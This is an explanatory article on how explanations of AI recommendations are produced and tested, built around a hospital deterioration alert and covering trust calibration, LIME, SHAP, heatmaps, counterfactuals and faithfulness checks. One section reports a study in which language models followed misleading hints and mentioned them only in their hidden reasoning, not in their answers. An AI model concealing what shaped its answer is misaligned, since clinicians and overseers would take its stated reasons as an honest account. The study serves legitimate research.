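# Explaining AI recommendations so that they can be checked: effects on operators, accidents and public trust

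## What explanations of AI recommendations are for

An AI recommendation is an output that a person, called the operator, may accept or reject before anyone acts on it. AI systems advise radiologists on mammograms, safety inspectors on which sites to visit, and air traffic controllers on which aircraft to turn. Many of the models are too large for an operator to follow their calculations, so developers attach an explanation of why the system produced the output. The explanation may be a ranked list of inputs, a few lines of prose, or a statement of what would have changed the result. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests these explanations.

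Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate, from each patient's record, the risk that a patient on a general ward will soon deteriorate badly. When the estimate reaches 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, an alert recommends moving the patient to intensive care. For one patient, the alert lists a fast pulse, low blood pressure and high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) as its reasons. The doctor on duty has to decide whether to move the patient. An unnecessary move takes a bed that someone else may need within the hour, but the patient may die if wrongly kept on the ward.

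### Who the explanation is for

The operator here is the doctor, who has one patient and a few minutes. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), list questions an operator might have about an AI system. Some are about the case at hand, such as why the system gave this output and not another. Others are about the system in general, such as when it fails and how to correct it. The doctor most needs to know whether this recommendation is a mistake, and the three reasons can help with that. Suppose the patient had a seizure an hour ago and has low blood pressure every day. Seizures raise pulse and lactate for a while, so a doctor who sees the reasons can recognise that each has another cause. With only the 0.40, the doctor would have nothing to compare with what they already know.

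The patient is the affected person, about whom others make the decision. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, hold that people in this position should be able to understand a result and, if necessary, challenge it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise counts the means to contest an incorrect decision among the aims of explanation. Meeting these aims takes more than the screen on the ward provides. A patient who collapsed without ever being flagged has at least as much reason to ask why as one who was flagged, but an explanation that appears only when the alert fires does not help that patient.

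The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines audits as formal reviews, internal or external, of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance with rules. Auditors can examine many alerts together, which reveals faults that no single alert would show. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An external check against 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had recognised this in routine use because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. Auditors therefore need explanations for many alerts, stored with enough detail about the inputs, model version and method for someone else to regenerate and test them.

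The public pays for the hospital and includes its future patients, but it will never read the alerts, so its opinion has to rest on what others report. Atf and Lewis borrow terms for two ways of reporting to the public. "Trust enforcement" presents selected facts to make people trust a system, while "trust empowerment" gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide how much to trust it, which may not be much.

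### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task, and reliance is how often people follow its recommendations.

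Trust affects how much people rely on AI advice but does not determine it. A doctor may trust an alert and still ignore it because every intensive care bed is full. Another may think it useless and follow it anyway because the hospital requires a written reason for each refusal. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice in the right cases, which has to be measured by counting their decisions.

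| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Doctor A accepts all of them, so A's overreliance is 100% and A's underreliance is zero. Doctor B accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so B's overreliance is 12/20, or 60%, and B's underreliance is 8/80, or 10%. Both doctors make 80 correct decisions, but A's 20 mistakes are all needless transfers, whereas B makes 12 needless transfers and leaves eight patients on the ward who should have been moved. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported only accuracy, which doesn't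 show this difference.

The table also leaves out what the doctor would have done unaided. If B had already decided to move a patient when the alert fired, B agreed with the alert, but it may not have influenced the decision. Raees and Papangelis describe a refinement, introduced in 2023, that records people's first judgement before the advice appears. It then measures how often they switch to correct advice after an initial mistake, and how often they keep a correct judgement when the advice is wrong. Most of the experiments in their review had people decide first, but there is no first judgement to record on a ward where the alert fires before the doctor has seen the patient.

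Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. Sánchez reviews an experiment that found a larger effect, in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. However, the researchers had made the advice wrong far more often than it is in clinical use.

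### From MYCIN to DARPA

For about fifty years, people have wanted machines that can explain their advice. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. When the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was using. In one published consultation, the program requested whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. Typing WHY displayed the rule that, given those findings, an infection caught outside the hospital would be strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, for one particular family of bacteria. The doctor could then type HOW to trace any of the findings back to another rule or to one of the doctor's earlier answers.

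As Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, noting whether each rule had succeeded. It answered questions by reading that tree and translating the rules into English. Because its explanations came from the same rules as its advice, a false explanation was hard to produce. Making explanations useful was harder. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by MYCIN's builders, reports that the program often misinterpreted what a user wanted to know and that its rules lacked the underlying medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its conditions. The builders also gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They did not list helping doctors refuse bad advice as a separate reason, but they did hold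 that doctors, who bear the moral and legal responsibility, must understand a conclusion well enough to answer for acting on it.

In Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and put never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth, at −0.45. More than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, and few of the physicians could have used such a system. Still, the ordering suggests that they expected the consultant to make mistakes and meant to check its advice.

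Engineers who studied cockpits and control rooms had found a similar problem. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Its common cause is false alarms, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The Epic model fits this account of disuse. It flagged 33% of the stays that involved sepsis and 17% of those that did not, and its published figures imply that only about 7% of stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, it would raise about 22 true alerts and 159 false ones, so it would be reasonable for a nurse to start ignoring them after a week.

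Lee and See explained both kinds of failure in terms of trust. Their examples of too much trust were the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of too little trust was paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They argued that the remedy for both is calibrated trust, which matches the system's real capability. They called trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it distinguishes between levels of capability. If the hospital alert is right nine times in ten on the surgical ward and five times in ten on the maternity ward, a doctor who trusts it about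 equally in both places has poor resolution, even if the average level of trust is correct.

The US defence research agency DARPA adopted this goal when it launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write that the programme aimed for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams built explainable models and ways of presenting the explanations, and another team drew on psychology to work out what makes an explanation effective. DARPA also insisted on tests with people. The planned experiments would compare users given full explanations, partial ones or none, and measure their satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

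"Appropriately" is the important word in that aim, because getting people to accept a system is a different goal from getting them to accept it when it is right. The distinction is easily lost. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the programme recalled how hard it had been to get people "to accept and trust AI", and to find good quantitative measures of whether explanations helped. The intended audience has also grown. Gunning and Aha wrote of an end user who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst, whereas *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* includes regulators, compliance officers and non-experts in general among the people whose trust the programme's approach should calibrate.

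### The argument and its weak points

These hopes add up to an argument with five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what led the model to its output.
2. The operator can use it, in the time available, to check the recommendation.
3. The operator therefore catches wrong recommendations and goes on accepting right ones.
4. Outsiders can check the explanation too.
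5. Trust then follows the system's real performance.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, as the hospital alert shows. The screen may list pulse, blood pressure and lactate when the model gave most weight to the hour at which a nurse ordered the blood test, because night-time tests go mainly to patients who already worry the staff. The doctor would then be checking three findings that had little to do with the recommendation, though the recommendation might still be right. Or the explanation may be true but list sixty weighted inputs, too many for anyone to work through at a bedside.

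An explanation can be true and short and still fail to prevent a mistake. With the patient who had the seizure, one doctor might read the three reasons, think of the seizure and keep her on the ward. Another, at the end of a night shift, might read the same reasons, find them all real and alarming, and send her to intensive care. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without making a clinician any better at telling correct output from incorrect.

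Outside checking fails for more mundane reasons. If the supplier updates the model in March and the hospital has kept only the text of its alerts, nobody can regenerate in June the explanation that a doctor saw in February. Staff trust can also lag behind changes in an alert's performance. If the laboratory changes its equipment and the alert gets worse, staff may keep trusting it out of habit. Once the developers repair it, staff may still distrust it because they remember the false alarms.

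Doctors may not need explanations to decide how much to trust an AI model overall, because they can use its track record. Researchers exposed the Epic model's failures by comparing its output with what happened to the patients, and a hospital could publish the same figures for its own alert. Such figures are easy to understand and do not depend on anyone's reading of the model's reasons. But a doctor who knows that 80 alerts in 100 are right still does not know whether a particular alert is one of the other 20. An explanation is worth the operator's time and effort only if it helps to identify those wrong alerts. Researchers can test this by comparing doctors who see the recommendation and the explanation with doctors who see the recommendation alone.

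## How an explanation of a recommendation is produced

Any of several calculation methods could have produced the three reasons on the hospital alert, and the screen does not show which one was used. For the same patient and the same model, some methods would list the patient's fast pulse as a reason and others would leave it out.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts explanations by the question an operator wants answered. Feature attributions, which score each input's contribution to the output, address why the model produced that output. Counterfactuals address how the output could have been different, and similar past cases address what else the model treats the same way.

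Some models are simple enough for their calculation to serve as the explanation. For the rest, developers use post hoc methods, which they run after training. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, from model-specific ones, which work only on a particular type, such as neural networks. A hospital that buys a product whose internal workings it cannot inspect can usually apply only model-agnostic methods.

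To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the alert depends on just three signs, each either present or absent: a fast pulse (P), low blood pressure (B) and high lactate (L). The model gives these risks:

| Signs present | None | P | B | L | P, B | P, L | B, L | P, B, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The patient who had the seizure shows all three signs, so her risk is 0.60, which exceeds the threshold of 0.40 and triggers the alert. Low blood pressure or high lactate alone adds 0.10 to the risk, but together they add 0.35, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they handle that extra 0.15.

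### Models simple enough to follow

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A scorecard gives points for each sign and adds them up. Suppose a fast pulse scores one point, low blood pressure and high lactate score two each, and the alert fires at four or more. For a patient with all three signs, the doctor sees 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and can check the sum in seconds. With this scorecard, the alert fires for exactly the same patients as with the model in the table.

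A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the outcome. Here one rule is enough: if blood pressure is low and lactate is high, alert; otherwise, do not. This rule too fires for the same patients, and it does not mention pulse. A fast pulse raises the risk in this model but never makes the difference between an alert and no alert. A doctor would learn that from the rule but not from the list of three reasons.

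Generalised additive models work with the exact readings. They have one curve for each input, showing how much each possible reading adds to the score, and the output depends on the sum. The doctor can see from the lactate curve how much more a reading of 4 adds than a reading of 2. When every curve is a straight line, the model is linear, and an input's contribution is its reading multiplied by a fixed weight. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this product implicitly compares the patient with someone whose reading is zero, which for pulse means someone whose heart has stopped.

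Separate curves cannot represent how signs reinforce each other. Adding the individual effects of low blood pressure and high lactate to the starting risk gives 0.30 instead of 0.45, so the alert would not fire. Designers can add a term for the pair, but each added term makes the model harder to read.

Images need a different approach, because no single pixel means anything to a pathologist. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, describe concept-bottleneck models, which first estimate features that a pathologist would recognise and then derive the diagnosis from those features alone. The pathologist can check the estimates against the slide. But someone must first label the features in the training images, which is expensive, and experts often disagree about the labels. Some researchers would nevertheless allow only interpretable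 models in high-stakes decisions.

### Fitting a small model around one case

Even a linear model becomes unreadable when it has thousands of inputs, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), builds a small linear model that imitates the large one only in the neighbourhood of a single case. It has four steps:

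1. Split the input into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a note, the patches of an image or the signs on a chart.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, and run the large model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, using no more than a fixed number of parts.

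The fit minimises the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the large model, g is the small one and π is the weight. The operator sees a short list of the parts that g uses, with a bar for each. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model has predicted flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The hospital alert has only eight possible combinations of signs, so explaining it requires no random sampling. If all eight count equally, the fitted weights are 0.10 for pulse and 0.20 each for blood pressure and lactate. If only the patient and the three copies nearest to her count (those with one sign removed), the weights are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. Both fits are correct, but they cover neighbourhoods of different sizes, and the developer sets the size. If the display has room for only two reasons, pulse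 is left out in both cases.

When there are hundreds of inputs, LIME has to sample, so two runs on the same patient can give different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this. A later paper, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME also misses patterns that cannot be expressed through separate parts of the input. If a model classes sepia-toned photographs as old, no list of patches will reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole image. And if the large model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no small linear model will imitate it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the small model fits and showing that figure to the user, which would at least warn a doctor when the reasons are a poor approximation.

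### Dividing the credit

Another defect of the equal-weight fit is that it predicts about 0.54 for the patient herself, although the model's output was 0.60, so the reasons do not add up to the recommendation they are meant to explain. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, guarantees that the reasons add up to the model's output.

It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. In SHAP the inputs take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit:

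φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The number of inputs in S is s, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For pulse:

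φ_P = 1/3 × (0.15 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.10

The same answer comes from adding the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives:

| Order of arrival | Pulse | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, B, L | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| P, L, B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B, P, L | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
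| B, L, P | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| L, P, B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| L, B, P | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.10** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

The shares add up to 0.50, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.60. The doctor would see this rise as a bar chart with three steps.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive division in which the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. These properties do not stop people from misreading the chart. A doctor who sees 0.20 beside blood pressure might conclude that with normal blood pressure the risk would be 0.40, still enough for an alert. According to the table of risks, it would be 0.30. The calculation has split the effect of combining blood pressure with lactate between the two inputs, and the chart does not show that they interact.

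The result also depends on what value replaces an "absent" input, since a model normally needs a value for every input. The calculation above used a normal reading. On a ward where most patients have just had surgery and a fast pulse is common, the supplier might reasonably use a fast pulse instead. The chart would then start at 0.15, pulse would get nothing, and blood pressure and lactate would get 0.225 each. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary such a baseline can be, using a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with every baseline set to zero. Being male gets 0 if the data record men as 0 but −10 if they record men as 1, although the man is the same and the two models are equivalent.

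United States law requires lenders who refuse credit to state their principal reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official guidance suggests two ways of finding these reasons. The lender may compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants, so the same refusal could come with different reasons.

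When inputs are correlated, the credit each one gets also depends on which version of SHAP is used. Suppose pulse and lactate always rise together on a ward, and the supplier removes pulse from the model. One version of SHAP fills in a missing reading with values typical of patients who share the known readings. A fast pulse then implies a high lactate, so pulse gets as much credit as lactate even though the model does not use it. *Feature Importance* (2023) notes more generally that a Shapley value can be large for an input with no functional role. Another version draws the missing reading from all patients, which gives an unused input no credit. But it also runs the model on combinations that never occur on the ward, such as a high lactate with a slow pulse, and nobody knows whether the model's output is sensible for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026)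 states that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

They conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against these explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Three inputs have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually approximates the calculation. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for doing so. A bar chart labelled "SHAP" on a ward screen therefore does not show which comparison, which treatment of missing readings and which approximation were used to produce it.

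### Heatmaps

For an image, a list of pixels with their shares would be useless, so the display colours the picture itself. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on convolutional neural networks. These pass an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a map of where in the image it found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last such layer and calculates how much the score for, say, "tumour" would rise if each cell of each map rose slightly. The average over a map becomes that map's weight. The method then adds the weighted maps together, sets every negative total to zero and stretches the result over the picture:

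heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th map and αₖ is its weight. The radiologist sees a warm-coloured patch on the scan.

The patch is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last maps had 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 42 cm wide, a cell would be 3 cm across, which is larger than most lung nodules. Setting negative totals to zero also hides evidence against the finding. If a smooth border lowered the score for a tumour, the heatmap would not show that effect.

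Innani and colleagues write that heat maps show where and how much, but not why in clinical terms, because pathologists think about glands and cell division, not pixels. A bright patch at the edge of a tumour is equally compatible with a model that responds to the shape of the cells and one that responds to the ink someone used to mark the tumour before scanning the slide. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that these maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

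Another way to make a heatmap is to cover one part of the image at a time with a grey square and record how far the score drops. This measures each part's influence directly, but the model may react to the square itself because it doesn't look like tissue. In their review, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue instead. Most research uses quick methods such as Grad-CAM because the more careful ones can take hours for one pathology slide. Different methods routinely highlight different parts of the same slide, so Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting heatmaps from two kinds of method and describing where they differ. A pathologist could then see when a bright patch depended on the choice of method.

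### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the recommendation to change. To find one, search for the altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and gets a different output. For the hospital alert:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.40

Here f is the model and d is the distance, the number of signs that have to change. Making the patient's pulse normal leaves a risk of 0.45, so the alert still fires. Making her lactate normal lowers the risk to 0.30 and cancels the alert, and so does making her blood pressure normal. These two changes are the only solutions at a distance of one.

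The screen might therefore read "no alert if lactate had been normal" or "no alert if blood pressure had been normal". Both statements are true, and whoever designs the display decides which one the doctor sees. A doctor who knows about the seizure can discount the lactate at once. If the screen mentions only blood pressure, the same doctor has to check the previous days' readings to find out that the patient's is always low. The obvious remedy is to show both. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommends giving several varied counterfactuals for much the same reason, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have hundreds of counterfactuals.

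For inputs that are exact readings, Wachter and colleagues search with this objective:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′. The first term penalises an altered case for missing the target, the second penalises it for differing from the real case, and the procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result also depends on how the distance d weighs changes in different variables. In one test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades, and the researchers searched for changes that would raise a weak student's predicted grade to average. With a plain squared distance, the search raised the student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and barely changed the entrance exam score. After the researchers adjusted for how widely each variable ranges, the grade average rose only to 2.9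 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1.

The preferred distance divides each change by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all cases fall. Suppose that either a fall of 2 units in lactate or a rise of 15 in blood pressure would cancel the alert. If the deviations on this ward are 0.5 and 15, the distances are 4 and 1, and the screen shows blood pressure because its distance is the smaller of the two. This breaks the tie between the two reasons, but it uses a statistic about other patients that has nothing to do with which reason is more useful to the doctor.

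Barocas and colleagues object that such scaling cannot measure how hard a change is in real life, and that inputs seldom change one at a time. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, and may be refused again. They add that choosing which factors to disclose gives the decision maker considerable power over the person affected. A doctor could make a related mistake with the explanation "no alert if lactate had been normal", which describes the model and does not mean that lowering the lactate would make the patient safer.

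A counterfactual also does not show that the factors it leaves out are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the output, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. In the ordinary sense of those words, a normal lactate would be sufficient to cancel this alert but not necessary, since a normal blood pressure would also cancel it.

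### Similar past cases

Doctors often judge a puzzling case by comparing it with ones they remember, and example-based explanations work similarly. A neural network converts each case into a long list of numbers before producing its output, and cases that it treats alike tend to have similar lists. The method finds the past cases whose lists are closest to the new case's and shows them with their outcomes. The doctor might see five earlier patients, four of whom deteriorated within a day.

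These examples can expose a bad comparison without any account of the model's reasoning. If all five patients had infections and none had had a seizure, the doctor has reason to doubt that their outcomes apply to the current patient. Innani and colleagues describe two further uses. Conflicting diagnoses among the nearest past cases are a reason for a person to look more closely, because the model has probably not learned to tell such cases apart. So is a large distance to even the nearest case, because the new case is then unlike anything in the training data.

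The display does not show what made the cases similar. Two slides may be rated as similar because the tissue looks alike or because the same scanner produced them. Innani and colleagues advise calibrating the similarity threshold separately for each institution and each type of scanner.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary prose. It produces the reasons as it produces all its text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so reasons that come after the recommendation cannot have influenced it. In a chain of thought, the reasoning comes first, and the words of the recommendation depend partly on the text before them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with a person thinking aloud, and notes that the result is "pre-interpreted" because it is already in readable sentences. Written reasons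 can also include things that a bar chart would not, such as that a seizure in the nurse's notes could account for the lactate.

Many current models first write a long passage of reasoning, often called thinking, and then a shorter answer for the user. The two can differ. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Across models, the share of cases with these words only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%.

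These figures probably overstate the gap. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", could easily appear in long reasoning for other reasons. A model might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without any hint. But keywords alone are unlikely to explain such large differences between models. On a hospital ward, the gap could mislead a doctor. If a senior consultant had written "probably sepsis" in the notes, the model's thinking might give weight to that opinion while its answer cited only pulse, blood pressure and lactate. The doctor would then mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

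Showing the doctor the full reasoning would help with this, but it would give the doctor a lot to read, and the reasoning may not match the model's computation either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut chains of thought short or put errors into them, and the models often gave the same answer anyway. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the hint may have shaped the reasoning that the model wrote down.

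When the recommendation comes from an image, the written reasons may have even less to do with it. Innani and colleagues point out that models that handle both images and text mainly describe what is in a picture, not which features led to a particular prediction, such as how long a patient will survive. Readers can mistake a fluent description of a tumour beside a survival estimate for the basis of that estimate.

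A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, uses one component to translate the model's internal activity into a short text and another to try to reconstruct the activity from that text alone, so it does not rely on the model's own account. In training, developers judge this text by how accurate the reconstruction is, and chains of thought by whether the answers are right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that people read both as reports of what the model did, although neither kind of training justifies this. A phrase such as "patient with signs of infection" might be enough to reconstruct the model's internal state without explaining to the doctor why the alert fired.

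## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

The three reasons on the hospital alert are a fast pulse, low blood pressure and high lactate. A doctor would probably find them sensible, since any doctor would name them as signs of danger, but that is weak evidence that they are why the model raised the alert. A program that listed the patient's abnormal readings without using the model would show the same three reasons.

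Researchers test whether an explanation is true of the model by changing the patient's data, the model or the explanation method, and checking whether the results are what they would expect if the explanation were true. They do this because they have no list of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation with.

### Removing the named inputs

If a reading contributed to the output, replacing it with a normal one should change the output. To test the alert for the patient who had the seizure, the developers would make each reading normal in turn, run the model again and record the new risk:

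| Readings made normal | Risk | Fall from 0.60 | Does the alert fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.45 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Lactate | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |

All three readings affect the risk, so the list passes the test as an explanation of the risk. It explains the alert less well, because the alert fires with or without the fast pulse. A tester therefore has to know whether the screen is meant to explain the risk or the alert.

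Now suppose the same screen is used with a different model, one that gives most weight to the hour at which a nurse ordered the blood test. Making all three readings normal lowers the risk only from 0.60 to 0.50, and the alert still fires. The developers can also run the test in reverse, keeping the three listed readings and replacing everything else in the record with typical values. The risk drops to 0.20, so most of the original score came from something outside the list. The reverse test reveals this omission even if nobody has thought of the hour, and the developers can then identify the hour by restoring the other inputs a few at a time.

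For a longer list, testers remove the inputs one at a time, in order of claimed importance, and watch how quickly the output falls. With the original alert, removing blood pressure and then lactate lowers the risk to 0.30 and then 0.15. A ranking that wrongly put pulse first and blood pressure second would lower it only to 0.45 and then 0.20. Testers also need to compare the result with removing inputs in random order, especially for images, where removing almost any large area lowers the score.

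A true explanation can fail the removal test. Suppose that two laboratories measured the patient's lactate and the model uses the higher result. If both results are high, removing either one may leave the alert in place, even though lactate may be the main reason for it. Testers have to remove such inputs together, so they need to know which inputs overlap.

Removing a reading can also create a patient record unlike any in the training data, so that the output changes because the record is unusual and not because the reading is missing. Retraining the model without the reading avoids this, but the retrained model may learn to get the same information from other readings. Its performance shows whether the task requires the reading, but not whether the original model used it.

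### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model and kept the input the same. They drew heatmaps of what had influenced the output of networks trained to recognise images. They then replaced the weights in each network's last layer with random numbers, redrew the heatmaps, and repeated this layer by layer down the network until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal as the layers are randomised.

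The researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, which combine simple patterns into objects. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a method that produces crisp outlines of objects, hardly did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in any picture and has learned nothing about what the picture shows. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between image and label to learn. Some methods still produced much the same maps as for a properly trained network.

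One way to scramble the hospital alert is to shuffle the eight risks in its table so that a patient with no signs gets 0.60 and a patient with all three gets 0.15. For the patient with all three, the program that lists abnormal readings would still show pulse, blood pressure and lactate. SHAP's shares would have to add up to −0.45, so its chart would look very different. Few doctors could tell these two explanations apart in ordinary use.

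Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Grad-CAM passes because its maps depend on the model's weights, but the maps could still misrepresent what those weights do. Failures extend beyond one old method. Hatherley and colleagues cite a later study in which post hoc methods gave intuitively reassuring explanations for models that had never been trained.

### Small changes and rival methods

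Suppose that a nurse takes the patient's pulse again and gets 113 instead of 112. The risk stays at 0.60, but the top reason changes from lactate to pulse. A doctor who saw both screens would reasonably wonder which to believe. Researchers measure this instability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

instability = ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Here x is the original case, x′ is a slightly altered copy and e is the list of scores the method gives to the inputs. The test needs many altered copies, because unstable spots may be rare. With methods that sample at random, such as LIME, it is worth running the same case several times first.

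A low instability figure does not show that an explanation is true of the model, since a screen that always showed the same three reasons would be perfectly stable. An explanation with a high figure may still be correct. If the model treats every temperature above 38.0 °C as a fever, its reasons should change between 37.9 and 38.1. Repeating the removal test on both sides of 38.0 °C would show whether the model's behaviour had changed.

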